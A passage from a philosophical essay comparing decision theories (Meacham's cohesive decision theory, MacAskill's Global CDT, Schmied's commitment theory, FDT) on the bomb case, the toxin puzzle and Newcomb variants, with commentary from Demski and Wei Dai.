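Here iu(w) is the value she initially gave to world w, and ic(w : s) is her initial probability for w, supposing she follows s. She then takes the act that s assigns to her present situation. Meacham calls this "cohesive decision theory".

The colon can stand for either an evidential or a causal supposition, and the recommendation in the bomb case can depend on which it is. The evidential version recommends Left, since following a strategy that includes Left is excellent evidence that there will be no bomb. The causal version recommends Left only if the prediction was made after the time when the agent's initial probabilities start. If the predictor was already dead by then, the agent's strategy can't have influenced the prediction, so the causal version recommends Right.

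People have asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now knows better. He replies that this objection begs the question if it assumes that reasonable acts are those with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs. He thinks we should accept his theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. By that standard the bomb case counts against it, since few people find it intuitive to burn to death to save $100. Meacham acknowledges that the theory has counterintuitive consequences. For example, its evidential version recommends one-boxing in transparent Newcomb. The theory also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar, even if she knows that she will drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

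None of these philosophers was writing about MacAskill's case. If we apply their principles to it, we get the following results.

| View | Drink the toxin once the money has arrived? | Take Left on seeing the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | No, though it may be rational to make oneself drink | No, though it may be rational to make oneself a Left-taker |
| Gauthier (1994) | Yes, if she planned to | No |
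| McClennen | Yes, if she resolved to | Yes, if she resolved to |
| Meacham, evidential version | Yes | Yes |
| Meacham, causal version | Yes | Only if the prediction came after her starting point |

### Two ways of separating the questions

MacAskill suggests that we can keep what is attractive about FDT by evaluating more than acts. Under his "Global CDT", the right act, disposition, or anything else we might evaluate is the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what she is like. MacAskill declines to call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Cooperating is an irrational act that comes from a disposition that was rational to have. In the bomb case, Global CDT recommends being a Left-taker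 if the agent can choose her disposition before the prediction, but taking Right once she is looking at the bomb.

Demski replies that we can evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm when its input is the sight of a bomb. If changing that output would also change what the predictor's simulation does, "Left" is the best output by Global CDT's own standard. The theory then implies that her algorithm should return "Left" and that she should take Right. MacAskill can say that these are answers to different questions, but she can't follow both because she can take only one box.

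In the July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied separates decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about when to make one's future self choose irrationally. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He says this gives the same practical advice as FDT, without the claim that it is rational to take a box with a bomb in it. In his version of the bomb case, the agent reaches for the Right box, finds that she can't betray her past self, and takes Left.

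Schmied objects that Global CDT breaks up a single idea, "act as you would have precommitted to", into separate judgements about dispositions, rules and characters. He also thinks it fails when a situation surprises the agent. Suppose a predictor demands $1 from an agent because a digit of pi she had never worked out is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have given her $2, provided she was someone who would pay when it was odd. Once she learns the digit, she knows the even result was never possible, so by her present beliefs a disposition to pay gains her nothing. Only a disposition she had formed earlier could lead her to pay. But this second objection is an objection only for someone who thinks she should pay, and MacAskill would probably be content if she kept her dollar.

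Schmied considers Meacham's theory the closest academic relative of FDT. He objects that it still evaluates acts, and so implies that it is rational to burn to death. He also finds it poorly motivated as a theory of decision, though he says he hasn't fully read the academic papers he criticises. He doesn't prefer commitment theory himself, but offers it to people who find FDT absurd. He believes that a full justification would have to rely on metaphysical claims that commitment theory avoids.

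Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good", but this is too strong. It would have been good to make each particular commitment in time, but it doesn't follow that making all of them now is good. A CDT agent who makes the great commitment today gains nothing from it in a case where the predictor died last year, and she could die by keeping it. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of his readers, but the predictor in the bomb case is long dead and was nearly perfect. An EDT agent has more reason to make the commitment, since she would bind herself at any time before she looks.

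Even when a commitment is made in time, its value depends on which predictors one expects to meet. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing for people who would one-box. Everyone then takes both boxes, so the two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and the one-boxers with $1,000. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that life often rewards trustworthy people and that such demons are rare. That is a reasonable assumption about the world, but not a logical truth.

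It is also unclear what holds Schmied's agent to her commitment. He writes that she would hate herself if she took Right. If she minds that more than burning, she prefers Left, and CDT would recommend it too. He also writes that she can't take Right, in which case she resembles Schwarz's automaton. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes a third possibility, that a past decision can have rational authority over a person who remains in control of what she does. But if the commitment has that authority when she faces the bomb, taking Left is rational, which is the claim Schmied wanted to avoid.

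Wei Dai objects to the proposal from the other side. Until someone rules out a simpler account, on which people should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answers that rationality could have two parts, one about decisions and one about commitments. Dai worries that this split would win FDT more supporters in the short run but leave its central concept more confused.

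### An agent who never made the commitment

Dai had earlier discussed the missing commitment in the comments on MacAskill's essay. Dai's selfish agent doesn't know whether she is real or a simulation, and takes Right because only the real agent can burn. Another commenter replied that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, so her choice of Right only reflects her failure to do so. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she could answer that, "given that no binding commitment was in fact made", it is now rational for her to take Right. He didn't know how to reply to her unless somebody could show that her selfish values were mistaken. The commenter then accepted that she would be rational to take Right.

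This is a notable concession from the inventor of UDT, but it covers only agents who care about themselves in this particular way. The commenter also suggested that such an agent could adopt UDT from then on, with values that count only copies of her in the same situation. Dai replied that the agent would then no longer have the same kind of selfish values, and that people probably can't make such a change binding.

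Even if MacAskill and Demski agreed to call being a Left-taker the "best policy" and taking Right the "rational act", they would still give different advice to an agent who is looking at the bomb and is free to take either box. MacAskill would tell her to take Right even if she had promised herself not to. Schmied's commitment theorist would tell her to take Left if she had committed to it. A defender of FDT would tell her to take Left whether or not she had committed to it.

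The advice she accepts also affects which policy she has. Someone who always does what she believes to be rational, and who believes that taking Right is rational, can't be a Left-taker without a device or a drug. She has the same difficulty as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who can't intend to drink a toxin that she expects to have no reason to drink. Believing FDT removes the difficulty, because the belief is enough to make her a Left-taker. That gives people a reason to want to believe FDT before the predictor examines them, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true, since a predictor could also reward people for believing that the earth is flat.
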